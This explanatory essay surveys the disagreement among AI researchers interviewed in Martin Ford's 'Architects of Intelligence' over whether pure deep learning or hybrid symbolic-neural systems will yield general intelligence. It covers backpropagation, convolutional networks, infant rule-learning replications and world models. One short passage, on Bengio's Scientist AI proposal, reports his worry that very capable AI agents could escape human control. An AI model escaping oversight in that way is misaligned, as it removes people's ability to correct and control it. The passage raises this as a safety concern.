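# Deep learning or hybrid systems: the disagreement in Martin Ford's interviews with AI researchers

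## How Ford put the question to AI researchers

Most of the advances in artificial intelligence (AI) since about 2012 have come from deep learning, which is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. Some researchers think better-designed and better-trained neural networks will be enough to build a machine that reasons and learns as broadly as a human does. Others expect such a machine to be a hybrid system, which combines neural networks with explicit components such as logical rules, search or a model of cause and effect. Martin Ford asked some of the best-known people in the field about this for *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), a book of interviews, and their answers conflicted sharply.

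Ford is an American futurist who studied computer engineering and founded a software company in Silicon Valley. He is best known for *Rise of the Robots* (2015), a bestseller about automation and job loss. In *Book Review*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka wrote that the word "futurist" had made him wary, but that he came to think Ford was knowledgeable and very well prepared.

Ford held 23 interviews between February and August 2018, nearly all of them at least an hour long. Professionals transcribed the recordings, the book's publisher Packt edited the transcripts for clarity, and each interviewee could then revise and expand the text. The printed answers are therefore closer to written statements than to spoken remarks, and interviewees had a chance to soften any harsh criticism of rival approaches that appears in the book.

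### Rules and weights

For decades "artificial intelligence" meant what researchers now call symbolic AI. Programmers decide what the symbols stand for and write rules for turning some strings of symbols into others, and the machine reasons by applying the rules. The expert systems of the 1980s worked this way. Their builders tried to capture the judgment of a physician or a mineral prospector in statements of the form "if this is true, then do that". Geoffrey Hinton, the University of Toronto computer scientist who did much to keep neural network research going, recalled that the attitude in the 1970s was to find out what the rules are first and worry about learning later.

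Instead of such rules, a neural network has layers of simple units, loosely modeled on neurons. Each connection between two units has a strength, or weight. Each unit multiplies the activity of the units below it by the weights on the connections, adds up the results, and passes on some function of the sum. In symbols, a unit with inputs x₁, x₂, … and weights w₁, w₂, … outputs f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …). With the right weights, a network can take in the pixels of a photograph at the bottom layer and output the word "cat" at the top. Its builders have to find those weights, but they don't have to write down what a cat looks like.

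Hinton gave Ford an example from the mid-1980s of a problem that both a symbolic program and a neural network could solve. Suppose a machine is given the facts that Charlotte's mother is Victoria and her father is James. A symbolic program with rules about family relations can infer that Victoria is married to James, provided the family has no divorces. Hinton's network received two words, such as "Charlotte" and "mother", and had to produce the third, "Victoria". It could draw the same inference without any rules about families. During training it had learned numerical features for each person, and the features of "Charlotte" combined with those of "mother" led to the features of "Victoria". Researchers call this a distributed representation, because many units together represent each concept and each unit helps represent many concepts.

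Backpropagation found those features, and Hinton explained it to Ford by first describing a less efficient method. That method starts with random weights and measures how well the network does on a set of examples. It then changes one weight slightly and tests the network again. If the network does better, it keeps the change. If the network does worse, it undoes the change or moves the weight in the opposite direction. It does this for each weight in turn, going through all of them many times. This works, but every small adjustment requires another round of testing.

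Backpropagation replaces the testing with calculation. The network processes a few examples, and the algorithm compares its outputs with the right answers and sends the discrepancies backward through the layers. Because every weight is known, the algorithm can calculate whether a slightly larger or smaller value for each one would have reduced the error. It then adjusts all the weights at once, changing each weight w by −η·∂E/∂w, where E is the error and η is a small step size. The procedure still has to run many times, but it is faster than the one-at-a-time method by a factor of roughly the number of weights, or about a billion for a network with a billion weights. Hinton compared the slow method to evolution, in which changes have to be tried because a gene's success depends on an environment that nobody can compute in advance.

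Several people invented versions of backpropagation independently. Hinton credited the psychologist David Rumelhart with the version they worked on together in the 1980s, and said that the press had given Hinton himself too much of the credit. For a long time, researchers struggled to train networks with more than a few layers, and in the early 1990s other methods did better on small datasets with less fiddling. According to Hinton, most experts concluded that a network could not learn all its weights from inputs and outputs alone, and that researchers would have to build in a lot of knowledge to make anything work.

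The turning point came in 2012, in a contest where programs had to name what was shown in photographs from ImageNet, a very large labeled collection. Two of Hinton's students entered a deep neural network that cut the error rate of the best existing systems almost in half. They mainly used techniques from the laboratory of Yann LeCun, who had developed the convolutional network and later joined Facebook. In this design, each unit processes only a small patch of the image, and the same detector is applied to every patch, so a network that has learned to detect a shape in one corner can detect it anywhere. Within two years, computer vision had switched to neural networks. Speech recognition had begun to switch a little earlier, after work by other Toronto students in 2009. Ford attributed the revival to decades of growth in computing power and a large increase in available data.

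Most of their profession had already told Hinton and his allies that networks would fail without hand-built knowledge, and the profession had been wrong about image recognition. The objection may still hold for reasoning or common sense, but this history helps explain why they were impatient with it in the 2018 interviews.

How a network learns matters to the argument as much as how it computes. In supervised learning, the network trains on examples that people have labeled, such as photographs marked "dog" or "no dog". Ford estimated that this accounted for perhaps 95 percent of practical applications at the time. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error and receives a reward when it succeeds, which suits games because failure does no harm there. In self-supervised learning, the network predicts one part of the data from the rest, such as the next word of a text, so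 the right answer is already in the data and nobody has to add labels.

The last term was LeCun's. Ford mostly said "unsupervised learning", and thought a real breakthrough in it would be one of the biggest events in AI so far. Hinton said that predicting what comes next doesn't fit neatly under "supervised" or "unsupervised". Interviewees who seem to disagree may therefore be using these terms differently.

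The goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Ford used to mean human-level AI. When Ford asked Hinton to define it, he first offered his own definition, an AI that can "reason in a general way, like a human". For readers, he gave the examples of HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and C-3PO in *Star Wars*, machines that could hold a conversation indistinguishable from a person's.

Hinton said he was happy with that definition, but others used different standards. Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, would have called a machine with the flexible common sense of an eighteen-month-old child a kind of AGI. LeCun thought conversation was a poor test because the judges are too easy to trick.

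### The people Ford chose

Ford conceded that any list of the most important people in AI is subjective, but he was confident that anyone who knew the field well would name largely the same people. Seven of the 23 people he interviewed had worked for Google or its parent company, Alphabet, and 19 worked in the United States. He chose a few for their knowledge of other subjects, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom for the dangers of superintelligence and James Manyika of the McKinsey Global Institute for the effect on jobs, so the book should not be treated as a poll of 23 experts on neural networks.

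In his introduction, Ford made a "very rough division" of the interviewees by their attitude to deep learning. One group contained Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, the three pioneers of the method, and four people who had extended it or built organizations around it: Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li, Jeff Dean and Demis Hassabis. He described most of the rest as "deep learning agnostics, or perhaps even critics". These included Tenenbaum and Gary Marcus, who both came to AI from the study of human cognition; Judea Pearl, who had won the Turing Award largely for his work on reasoning with probabilities; Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI; and Stuart Russell, Daphne Koller, Barbara Grosz and David Ferrucci. Ford thought all of them would admire what deep learning had done and probably still call it "one tool in the toolbox".

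Several researchers did not fit neatly into either camp. Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain project and is firmly on the deep learning side, told Ford that he really hoped for something better than deep learning. Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, named symbol manipulation, which older AI systems could do, as one of the milestones still ahead, though he wanted to reach it with new techniques. Koller, on the other side, called deep learning a very significant step and saw no reason to throw it out, but expected human-level AI to take at least one more big leap. Bengio also said that the existing methods were not enough. Hardly anyone in the book argued that the deep learning of 2018 was complete, and they disagreed mainly over what to add to it.

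### What he asked them

Ford asked everyone about jobs, the path to AGI, and the risks of AI. He asked about neural networks as part of the path to AGI, and worded the question differently each time. He asked Etzioni whether deep learning was the primary path forward or "just one part of the story". He described two camps to Ng, one expecting "neural networks all the way" and the other a hybrid with ideas such as symbolic logic, and asked where Ng stood. He asked Hinton a harder version, which was whether the field should invest *exclusively* in neural networks or whether Hinton was open to combining them with more traditional approaches.

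Those wordings amount to different questions. A researcher can consistently believe that deep learning is the main path and that it would be foolish to invest only in deep learning. Hinton flatly rejected hybrids when Ford asked him about exclusive investment. Bengio also rejected the hybrid label, but Ford had asked him a milder question about the "primary way" to AGI.

Ford also asked whether a system could learn everything or whether its designers had to build in some structure before learning starts. He put this to Bengio and LeCun as a challenge, and to Pearl as a possible consequence of Pearl's own view that machines need a way to represent causes. He sometimes relayed one interviewee's opinion to another, telling Tenenbaum that Hinton had been very dismissive of hybrids and asking Ng about Pearl's complaint that AI research neglected causality. Ng agreed that deep learning didn't handle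 causality, but he considered this one of hundreds of gaps and said he did not see it holding back the valuable projects he knew of.

The answers are hard to compare because the researchers meant different things by "hybrid." Ng meant an everyday engineering practice. His company combined deep learning with traditional computer vision tools when a client had too little data for a neural network alone, though he still expected the long-term trend to be toward neural networks. Marcus meant a combination of deep learning and symbol manipulation, and he did not think AGI was possible without it. Hinton pictured a system in which a neural network only served a symbolic reasoner. Bengio wanted to use neural networks for the old problems of reasoning and planning, and refused to call that a hybrid.

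Whether AlphaGo counts as a success for deep learning or for hybrid systems depends on the definition used. Ford's introduction lists the DeepMind program, which defeated the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016, among the triumphs of deep learning. Tenenbaum pointed out that it was not a pure deep learning system. Its neural networks made quick guesses about promising moves, but the program also searched through a tree of possible continuations, a technique from an earlier era of AI.

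The researchers also used "structure" in different senses. Bengio and LeCun meant the layout of a network, such as the repeated detectors of a convolutional network, which build in the assumption that a shape means the same thing wherever it appears. Marcus wanted a machine to start with concepts, such as that of an object that persists and moves along a continuous path. Koller was thinking of a model's subject matter. In medicine, for example, designers can write what they already know into the model, which makes it easier to understand and makes up for scarce data. She also saw advantages in learning from the data alone, and would have liked to combine the two approaches. LeCun told Ford that everybody, himself included, accepted the need for some structure, and that they disagreed about how much and what kind.

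## Hinton, Bengio and LeCun on building intelligence from neural networks

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all expected intelligence to come from neural networks that learn, and Ford grouped them together. But they gave him different reasons and disagreed about how much was still missing. They have diverged further in their later work.

### Hinton: vectors between the symbols

Hinton thought symbolic AI rested on a mistaken inference. When people talk or do sums, symbols go in and symbols come out, so researchers assumed that everything in between must be symbols too. In Hinton's view, a large vector of neural activity lies between the input and output. This vector is a long list of numbers showing how active each neuron is. In his family-trees network, the inputs "Charlotte" and "mother" and the output "Victoria" are symbols, but nothing between them looks like a sentence or a rule.

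A simplified example, with invented features, shows how such a network can infer a fact it was not trained on. Suppose the network describes each person by generation, sex and branch of the family, so that Charlotte is (3, female, A). From facts about other relatives, it has learned that "mother" moves back one generation, sets the sex to female and keeps the branch. Charlotte's mother is then (2, female, A), which is Victoria. "Father" gives (2, male, A), which is James. From other couples, the network has learned that "husband" keeps the generation and branch and sets the sex to male. Given "Victoria" and "husband", it therefore outputs (2, male, A), or James, even though their marriage was not in the training examples.

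A skeptic could reply that the network has learned the symbolic program's rules in another form. Hinton could accept that, because his point was that nobody had to write the rules down. But the example involves a step or two of inference in a small and very regular family, so it is weak evidence about long chains of reasoning.

Hinton was most excited that the learned features captured the meanings of words. This also won over a psychologist who refereed the paper for *Nature* in 1986. Bengio later built the same kind of network for real text and trained it to predict the next word from a few words of context. Training for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, starts with the same task.

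Hinton also told Ford that loading facts into a machine was the wrong way to give it knowledge. A symbolic system can copy a fact from one database to another, but a neural network's knowledge is in the strengths of its connections, and one person's connection strengths would be useless in another person's differently wired brain. People therefore teach each other largely by example. Hinton cited Donald Trump's tweets, which he thought conveyed few facts but showed followers how to react to a situation. He may have overstated this, since someone who reads that Canberra is the capital of Australia does learn a fact from a sentence.

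When Ford raised hybrid systems, Hinton compared people in conventional AI to car makers who admit that electric motors have become very good, and then use one to inject petrol into a petrol engine. He said they wanted deep learning as "a kind of low-level servant" to their symbolic reasoning, and didn't see that they were "being swept away".

Hinton's analogy is more a forecast than an argument. He assumes that symbolic reasoning is the petrol engine, an old technology on its way out, which is the point the critics dispute. He also describes an unusually silly hybrid, whereas in many real hybrid cars the motor and the engine both drive the wheels. AlphaGo succeeded with an arrangement close to the one Hinton was mocking, in which neural networks served a tree search.

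Hinton gave two arguments for the forecast. The first was that experts had insisted vision and speech systems needed hand-built knowledge, and had been wrong. That is some evidence about reasoning, but one would expect networks to do best at perception. The second was that the brain works by large vectors of neural activity interacting with each other. If so, networks can reason in principle, but a hybrid might still be a quicker way to build a machine that reasons.

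Hinton expected reasoning to come late. He pointed out that it evolved late in humans, on top of machinery that had evolved for other purposes. He told Ford that networks would become much better than people at interpreting medical images while remaining a lot worse at reasoning about them. He said it would be "quite a long time" before large networks reasoned as well as people.

He kept to this order after he won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. In *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, the podcast host Yascha Mounk asked him why the logical approach had failed. Hinton replied that its supporters had started with deliberate reasoning, which is distinctively human, when they should have started with the perception and motor control that people share with other animals. Once those are solved, he said, "reasoning comes next". He asked Mounk to choose between two absurd claims, that all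 dogs are male and all cats female, or the reverse. Hinton said that most men in his culture find the first more natural because the features that make up "dog" overlap more with those of "man", and that no logic explains the preference.

Language models had given him a new argument by then. They start with no innate knowledge of language but learn grammar extremely well, which the linguist Noam Chomsky had said was impossible. This is strong evidence that a general learning method can acquire grammar from enough text, but much weaker evidence about how children learn it, because they hear far less language than these models are trained on.

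By November 2026 Hinton was saying that AI was about to produce superintelligence, according to the Chinese translation of a PBS interview in 观察者网's *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026). He had evidently stopped expecting a long wait for general reasoning, but his view of the method was the same. He told PBS that programmers write only the procedure a network uses to learn from data, and don't really know what knowledge the network has extracted.

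### Bengio: old problems, new building blocks

Bengio was more willing than Hinton to say what deep learning lacked. He told Ford that its main concepts were here to stay but were "not enough to get us to AGI". Borrowing a metaphor from LeCun, he compared researchers to climbers who approach the top of one hill and see a series of others behind it.

Bengio most wanted to add causal understanding to neural networks, because it lets people cope with situations very different from any they have met. Someone who has never had a car accident can still imagine one and work out what to do. A network trained on labeled examples learns the statistics of those examples, which may not hold elsewhere. In 2018 he favored research in which a software agent explores a virtual world, changes things and sees what happens, because watching the effects of its own actions helps it tell causes from correlations.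 He hoped such agents would also learn what words mean by connecting them with objects and actions, which he thought was hard to do from text alone.

Ford asked whether this would take a hybrid system, and Bengio replied, "It's not that it's a hybrid system." He said classical AI had studied something important, how people combine pieces of information step by step, but its systems did not learn. He wanted to solve the same problems with the building blocks of deep learning. Networks would still represent word meanings as patterns of numbers, but they would need new architectures and training methods to reason, plan and infer explanations.

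Backpropagation can adjust every part of a fully trainable system together, including the part that reasons. If a network instead passes its output to a fixed set of rules, training can improve the network, but somebody has to correct the rules by hand. Bengio agreed with the critics about which abilities were missing but disagreed about how to build them.

Bengio's sharpest exchange with Ford was about babies. Ford said that a newborn can recognize faces, so the brain must have some structure from the start and can't just be "raw neurons working on pixels". "You're wrong!" Bengio answered. He said it is raw neurons, but the baby's brain has a particular architecture that responds to something circular with two dots inside it. When Ford insisted that this structure existed before any learning, Bengio agreed at once. He said the designs of artificial networks also exist before learning, and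 that deep learning researchers do the work that evolution did for animals.

Ford had a point, though, because a detector for a circle with two dots encodes fairly specific knowledge about the world, and calling it architecture doesn't make it less innate. Bengio's better reply was that engineers could easily hardwire a face detector but would gain nothing, because networks learn to recognize faces very quickly. He would rather build in things that help with harder problems.

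Bengio's example was attention, which he called central to the success of machine translation. To produce each word of a translation, a network with attention scores every word of the original for relevance, turns the scores into weights a₁, a₂, … that add up to 1, and combines the words' vectors v₁, v₂, … into the sum a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …. Because the weights change with the content of the sentence, the design builds in the assumption that useful information may be anywhere in the input and that its location depends on what the input means. The design contains no facts about French or English. Bengio accepted innate structure of this kind, which consists of broad assumptions about the world and the task, and contrasted it with the kind of knowledge found in an encyclopedia. He was sure that common sense, too, would emerge from learning.

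His current research addresses the gap he described to Ford. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a system called Scientist AI with two parts. A world model generates theories about what causes the observed data, and an "inference machine" uses those theories to answer questions. The world model gives each theory T a probability based on the data D:

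P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × 2^(−length of T in bits)

A theory scores well if it makes the data likely and is short. To answer a question X, the inference machine averages over the theories:

P(answer | X, D) = Σ P(answer | X, T) × P(T | D), summed over all theories T

If two theories are equally probable and only one predicts that an action will cause harm, the system should report a 50% chance of harm. An ordinary network might rely on just one of the theories and give a wrong answer with high confidence.

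Nobody can list every theory, so neural networks would have to approximate both calculations. Bengio and colleagues contrasted this with language models, which learn to produce answers directly and never separate their knowledge into causes and effects. They expected their design to need less data, and used Go to explain why. The rules fit on one page, although playing well takes a large network, and a machine that knows the rules can generate as many practice games as it needs. A machine that had learned how some part of the world behaves could likewise generate its own training examples. Bengio and colleagues also noted that people write about as well as ChatGPT after reading far less, and took this as a sign that current methods may be missing something fundamental.

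So far this is mostly a plan. As of that paper, researchers had tried the methods only on short theories in narrow domains, using networks much smaller than the leading models. The authors also acknowledged that systems of this kind had done best when given the rules, as in games, and had been less successful when they had to learn them.

Many people would call Scientist AI a hybrid, since it joins neural networks to an explicit causal model. Bengio could answer that networks would both write the causal theories and reason from them, so the plan is consistent with what he told Ford. His view of agents has changed, though. In 2018 he wanted machines to learn about causes by acting, and he dismissed warnings about superintelligence as science fiction. Scientist AI is meant to have no goals and to take no actions beyond answering questions, because he and his coauthors now think that very capable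 agents could escape human control. It could still suggest experiments for people to run. Hinton, who told Ford that people should worry about nuclear war and engineered viruses and not about "ultra-intelligent systems", has also become alarmed. But LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

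### LeCun: learning how the world works

When Ford suggested that LeCun believed intelligence would emerge from fairly generic networks, LeCun called that an exaggeration. He guessed that Ford was thinking of critics such as Marcus, whom LeCun had debated that day, and perhaps Etzioni. LeCun said that Etzioni, who had been in the field for a while, held a considerably milder view, and that Marcus's view wasn't well accepted in the field because he wrote critically about deep learning without contributing to it. That explains why researchers might not listen to Marcus, but it has no bearing on whether he is right. On the technical question, LeCun thought that machines would not, in the long run, need explicit structures for manipulating symbols or for representing the nested phrases of language.

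His own convolutional network shows how much structure he was comfortable with. A unit connected to every pixel of a 1,000-by-1,000 image needs a million weights. A convolutional unit that covers a 5-by-5 patch needs 25, and the network uses the same 25 everywhere. The output at position (i, j) is

y(i, j) = f(Σ w(a, b) × x(i + a, j + b))

where x is the image and the sum runs over the patch. The weights w don't depend on i or j, which is what lets one detector serve the whole image. Because the sum leaves out distant pixels, the design also assumes that nearby pixels belong together. Another operation, called pooling, makes the output change little when the image shifts slightly. The designer never says which patterns to look for, and training finds them. LeCun regarded hardwiring of this sort as a legitimate way to cut corners until somebody discovered a general enough learning method.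 He noted that the cortex looks very uniform under the microscope, whether it handles vision or planning, which suggested to him that one general method might be enough.

LeCun's proposed method was self-supervised learning. In their first months, babies learn that the world has three dimensions, that a hidden object is still there, and that unsupported things fall. They learn this mostly by watching, before anyone can teach them in words. He thought a machine that learned to predict the world in this way would gather enough background knowledge for common sense to emerge. A machine learning to drive by pure trial and error, he said, would have to go off a cliff thousands of times before it learned not to. A person can learn in about 15 hours because they already have a model of the world that lets them predict what will happen if they turn the wheel. LeCun admitted that nobody knew how to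 make machines learn such models reliably.

He and his colleagues have since tested this. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, studied V-JEPA, a network that learns from video with parts masked out. An encoder turns the video into vectors, and a predictor guesses the vectors for the masked part. Because the predictor doesn't have to guess the pixels, the encoder can ignore details that nobody could predict. However, the encoder could also make every prediction correct by giving every video the same vector. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) explains that designs of this type reduce this risk by using a second encoder to produce the target vectors.

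The researchers borrowed their test from infant psychology. They showed the network pairs of videos, one possible and one physically impossible, that differed in one respect, such as whether a ball that rolls behind a screen comes out. They measured surprise as the gap between the network's prediction and what happened next, and the network passed if this gap was larger for the impossible video. Guessing would give 50 percent. V-JEPA scored 98 percent on one set of videos, 66 percent on a second and 62 percent on a third. It did well on object permanence, and even a version trained on about a week of video beat chance. Garrido and colleagues concluded that a network can learn such concepts without anyone building them in. However, when they tested a smaller version on each property separately, they found no significant gain over untrained networks on solidity or collisions.

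Models did much worse on a harder test in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025), which used newer videos with moving cameras and more natural lighting. The four models tested, three of them versions of V-JEPA, scored between 50 and 54 percent, while people scored 96 percent. A version trained on more than 1.7 million hours of video scored 52 percent, and one trained on 472 hours from cameras worn by three young children, which is closer to what a baby sees, scored 50 percent. Su and colleagues noted that real children see far more than 472 hours, and that they also move around and handle things. They suspected that data about the learner's own actions might be what the models lacked. Adding it would bring LeCun's program closer to what Bengio wanted in 2018. Together, the two studies support LeCun's claim that object permanence can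 be learned from video, but only for simple scenes, and more video alone did not bring the models close to human scores on the harder test.

LeCun is still pursuing the approach. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which he coauthored, presents a version designed to train stably from raw pixels. He has also left Meta, Facebook's parent company, after 12 years. According to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026), he raised a reported $1 billion for a new company, AMI, to build "world models" that learn how the physical world behaves.

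LeCun now mainly criticizes language models. In Seoul in October 2026, as IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reported, he granted that predicting the next word works very well for programming and mathematics, but said that most of the real world is much less predictable than text. He pointed out that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours, while no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. He had already told Ford that language is a by-product of intelligence and that orangutans have plenty of common sense without it, and he still wants machines to learn from watching the world, as he did then. He also still supports deep learning, although language models are its best-known product and learn by self-supervision, the method he recommended to Ford. He now says that world models must capture physical laws and causes, which several critics found missing from deep learning,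 but he expects a neural network to learn them.

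## Marcus, Tenenbaum and Pearl on what neural networks lack

In *Architects of Intelligence*, Marcus, Tenenbaum and Pearl all gave neural networks a place in an intelligent machine, mainly for recognizing patterns, but each named something else the machine would need. Marcus wanted rules that apply to any item, familiar or not. Tenenbaum wanted the machine to start out with ideas about objects and people, and Pearl wanted it to have a model of causes and effects. Bengio and LeCun agreed with parts of this list but expected networks to learn these abilities. The networks of 2018 clearly lacked them, so the critics had to explain why more training wouldn't supply them.

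### Marcus: rules and similarity

Marcus's argument began with English verbs. In 1986 James McClelland and David Rumelhart, the psychologist who worked with Hinton on backpropagation, showed that a neural network could learn the past tense and make childlike mistakes such as "goed". Marcus and his graduate adviser, Steven Pinker, studied when and how children make these mistakes and found that the details didn't match the network's. They proposed that children use a hybrid of two methods. Memory handles "sing" and "sang", and helps with similar words such as "ring" and "rang". A rule, "add -ed", handles a verb such as "rouge", which may not sound like anything the speaker has heard before.

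Marcus thought the neural networks of 2018 could still only draw on memory of similar cases. One of his examples was a Google captioning program that could describe children playing frisbee, a common subject for photographs, but mistook a parking sign covered in stickers for a refrigerator full of food and drinks.

In 1999 Marcus and three colleagues tested whether seven-month-old babies could learn rules. Sixteen babies each listened to two minutes of three-syllable "sentences". Some heard an A-B-A pattern, such as "ga ti ga", and the others heard A-B-B, such as "ga ti ti". The researchers then played both patterns with new syllables, "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", and timed how long each baby looked toward the source of the sound. On average the babies looked for 9.0 seconds when the pattern was new to them and 6.3 seconds when it was familiar. Fifteen of the 16 showed this preference.

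Two more experiments, with 16 babies each, were designed to rule out simpler explanations. In one, the researchers chose the consonants so that babies could not tell the patterns apart by memorizing a sequence of voiced and unvoiced sounds. In the other, they compared A-A-B with A-B-B, so that noticing a doubled syllable would not be enough. Fifteen babies in one experiment and all 16 in the other again looked longer when the pattern was unfamiliar.

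The team also tried the task on a simple recurrent network, a popular model of language learning that reads one word at a time and keeps a trace of what came before. It failed because of how backpropagation trains the network, which is to change the weight on each connection in proportion to x·δ, where x is the activity of the unit below and δ is the error signal from above. If each syllable has its own input unit, the unit for "wo" is never active during training, so x is 0 and its weights don't change. Learning that "ga ti" is followed by "ti" therefore doesn't teach the network what follows "wo fe".

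Modelers could respond by making the network's inputs stand for features of sounds. What the network learns about one syllable then carries over to others with the same features, although the consonants in the second experiment were chosen to prevent this. Other researchers had already extended the recurrent network so that it could transfer a pattern to a new vocabulary, but it needed examples of correct sentences in that vocabulary, which the babies had not been given. Marcus and his colleagues blamed the network designs popular at the time, which had no way to represent a variable such as "the second item, whatever it is". They didn't claim that no network could do the task, and they pointed to a less common design that could represent variables. Their result therefore doesn't automatically apply to later networks with attention, which can compare items by content wherever they occur.

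Marcus told Ford that the experiment had "really nailed" the ability of very young babies to recognize abstract patterns, but later work has made that hard to believe. In *The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy*, Rabagliati, Ferguson and Lew‐Williams (2018) combined 63 experiments with 1,318 infants and found that babies were most likely to learn such patterns from meaningful material, such as speech or pictures of animals. They also worried that small samples and a bias toward publishing positive results had distorted the literature.

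Geambașu, Spit and colleagues reported a closer test in *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants* (2023). They obtained the original recordings and repeated the second experiment with 96 babies in four Dutch laboratories. The babies looked at unfamiliar patterns for 6.60 seconds and familiar ones for 6.52 seconds, a negligible difference. Two laboratories had technical faults, one in the order of the test sentences and one in recording the last few trials, but none of the four found a difference close to the original one. Geambașu and colleagues suggested that the synthetic English syllables might have sounded too strange to Dutch babies for them to notice the pattern.

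*ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026) makes that explanation less plausible, because it used new syllables made to suit babies from many language backgrounds. Thirty laboratories tested 839 infants aged five to twelve months, and the main analysis covered 650 of them. It found strong evidence of no rule-learning effect. Age, growing up with more than one language, and the testing method made no significant difference. Only one of the 31 samples showed any sign of rule learning. Researchers tested 86 of these infants again six months later, and *Brief Report* found no evidence of rule learning on either occasion.

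Looking time is a crude measure, and a baby who has noticed a pattern may not look longer when it changes. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, an overview of the project behind the 30-laboratory study, acknowledges that the methods have limits that larger samples can't fix. So the new results don't prove that babies can't learn such rules, but the 1999 experiment is no longer good evidence that they can. Marcus's point about adults still holds, since an adult who has never come across the verb "rouge" can form its past tense. But if people acquire this ability later than he thought, they have had more time to learn it from experience, and his case for building it into a machine is weaker.

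Marcus also gave Ford an example from the video game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. DeepMind had trained a system that seemed to have discovered the clever strategy of breaking through the wall and trapping the ball above it, where it would knock out many bricks by itself. Marcus said that moving the paddle up by three pixels would make the system break down, because it had memorized what to do in particular situations and had not learned what a wall was. He gave Ford no source for this. Even if he was right about that system, a network trained with paddles at many heights might have coped. Marcus's worry would then be that the designer has to think of every such variation in advance, which is impossible outside a game.

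Marcus proposed building more into learning machines from the start. Early in 2018 he had published a list of ten things they should have, and he described several to Ford, including variables and operations on them, causality, the difference between this bottle and bottles in general, and the knowledge that objects move along connected paths. He asked Ford to imagine a world with a *Star Trek* transporter, in which anything could appear anywhere at any moment. Nobody could learn much there, he said, so evolution may have wired in the assumption that objects don't move that way. He also listed translation invariance, the principle that a thing stays the same when it moves. LeCun's convolutional networks already build in a version of this for images, so Marcus was partly asking for more of something LeCun accepted.

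Marcus proposed combining deep learning with symbol manipulation. Deep learning would classify sensory input, unless someone found a more efficient method, and symbols would represent knowledge that people can write down in sentences or mathematics. To show why both are needed, he described an experiment in which researchers placed a sticker of a psychedelic toaster beside a banana, and a neural network classified the image as a toaster with high confidence. A person sees a banana with an odd sticker next to it, because people use what they know about the world to interpret what they see.

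Marcus told Ford much less about how to connect the two parts. The company he co-founded in 2014, Geometric Intelligence, worked on learning from less data, and he said it could match deep learning at recognizing handwritten characters with half as many examples. This partly answers LeCun's complaint that Marcus criticized deep learning without contributing to it, but recognizing characters is a perceptual task, so the result provides little evidence about whether symbols help a machine reason.

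### Tenenbaum: objects, people and programs

Tenenbaum also argued from research on babies, but instead of the syllable experiment he relied on work by the Harvard psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and others, who had found that infants of two or three months already understand the world as made of solid objects that don't pop in and out of existence. He thought babies also come prepared to see people as agents who act because they want something. In 1950 the computing pioneer Alan Turing had suggested building a child's mind and then educating it, and had guessed that such a mind would be like a new notebook, with a little mechanism and many blank pages. Tenenbaum liked the plan but thought modern research had shown that babies start with much more built in than Turing guessed.

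Infants can still learn something in two months. Garrido and colleagues later found that a network can learn object permanence from video, at least for simple scenes. An ability that appears early may therefore be innate or just easy to learn. Tenenbaum's better evidence was that children learn from very few examples. A child who has been shown one giraffe can recognize the next. Someone who sees a finger swipe across a touchscreen once or twice understands that the swipe made the screen change, though that is too little data for a statistically significant correlation. To learn so much from so few examples, a child must already have some assumptions, whether from evolution or from earlier learning.

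Tenenbaum wanted to write such assumptions as probabilistic programs, which are programs with random choices in them. A program of this kind describes how some observation could have come about. Here is a very small one, about a man who walks into a kitchen:

1. Choose his goal: coffee with probability 0.5, tea with probability 0.5.
2. Choose his first step: if the goal is coffee, he goes left with probability 0.9, and if it is tea, he goes left with probability 0.3.

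Running the program forward produces imaginary men in kitchens. In 1,000 runs, about 500 will want coffee, and 450 of those will go left. Of the 500 who want tea, 150 will go left. Now suppose that a real man goes left. To work out what he wants, the machine keeps the 600 runs that match and throws away the rest. Coffee was the goal in 450 of them, so the probability that he wants coffee is 450/600, or 0.75. Bayes' rule gives the same answer directly:

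P(coffee | left) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

If he takes a second step to the left, with the same probabilities as before, the figure rises to 0.9.

A network could learn this particular association between going left and wanting coffee, but the program has the advantage that its parts have meanings and can be reused. If the second line instead says that people usually walk toward the place where they believe they will find what they want, it covers any person, object or room, and only one fact has to change if somebody moves the coffee. Another line could let the man be wrong about where the coffee is. Tenenbaum said that his group had used programs like this to build accurate models of how people, including young children, work out what others want and believe. In the 2000s he and his students developed a language for writing such programs, called Church after the logician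 Alonzo Church.

Tenenbaum admitted that running such programs backward is hard. A program with 20 yes-or-no choices can run in more than a million ways, and a useful model of everyday life would have far more. Researchers had therefore begun to use neural networks to guess quickly which of these ways are worth considering. He was referring to this hybrid system when he told Ford, "We don't just imagine it, we actually have it." Bengio's later plan for Scientist AI divides the work in a similar way.

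AlphaGo was Tenenbaum's best-known example of that arrangement. If a player has 200 legal moves and the opponent has 200 replies to each, there are 40,000 positions to examine only two moves ahead. A network that picks out five promising moves at each turn cuts this to 25, so the program can search much further. Tenenbaum still gave the network most of the credit, calling it and its training methods the "secret sauce". AlphaGo is good evidence that a network and an explicit search can work well together. But the explicit part is easy to write for Go, because the rules are short and exact. No one has a similar set of rules for kitchens, and in the coffee example a person had to write down the goals and the probabilities. Hinton's complaint about hand-built knowledge applies here, unless the machine can learn to write its own programs.

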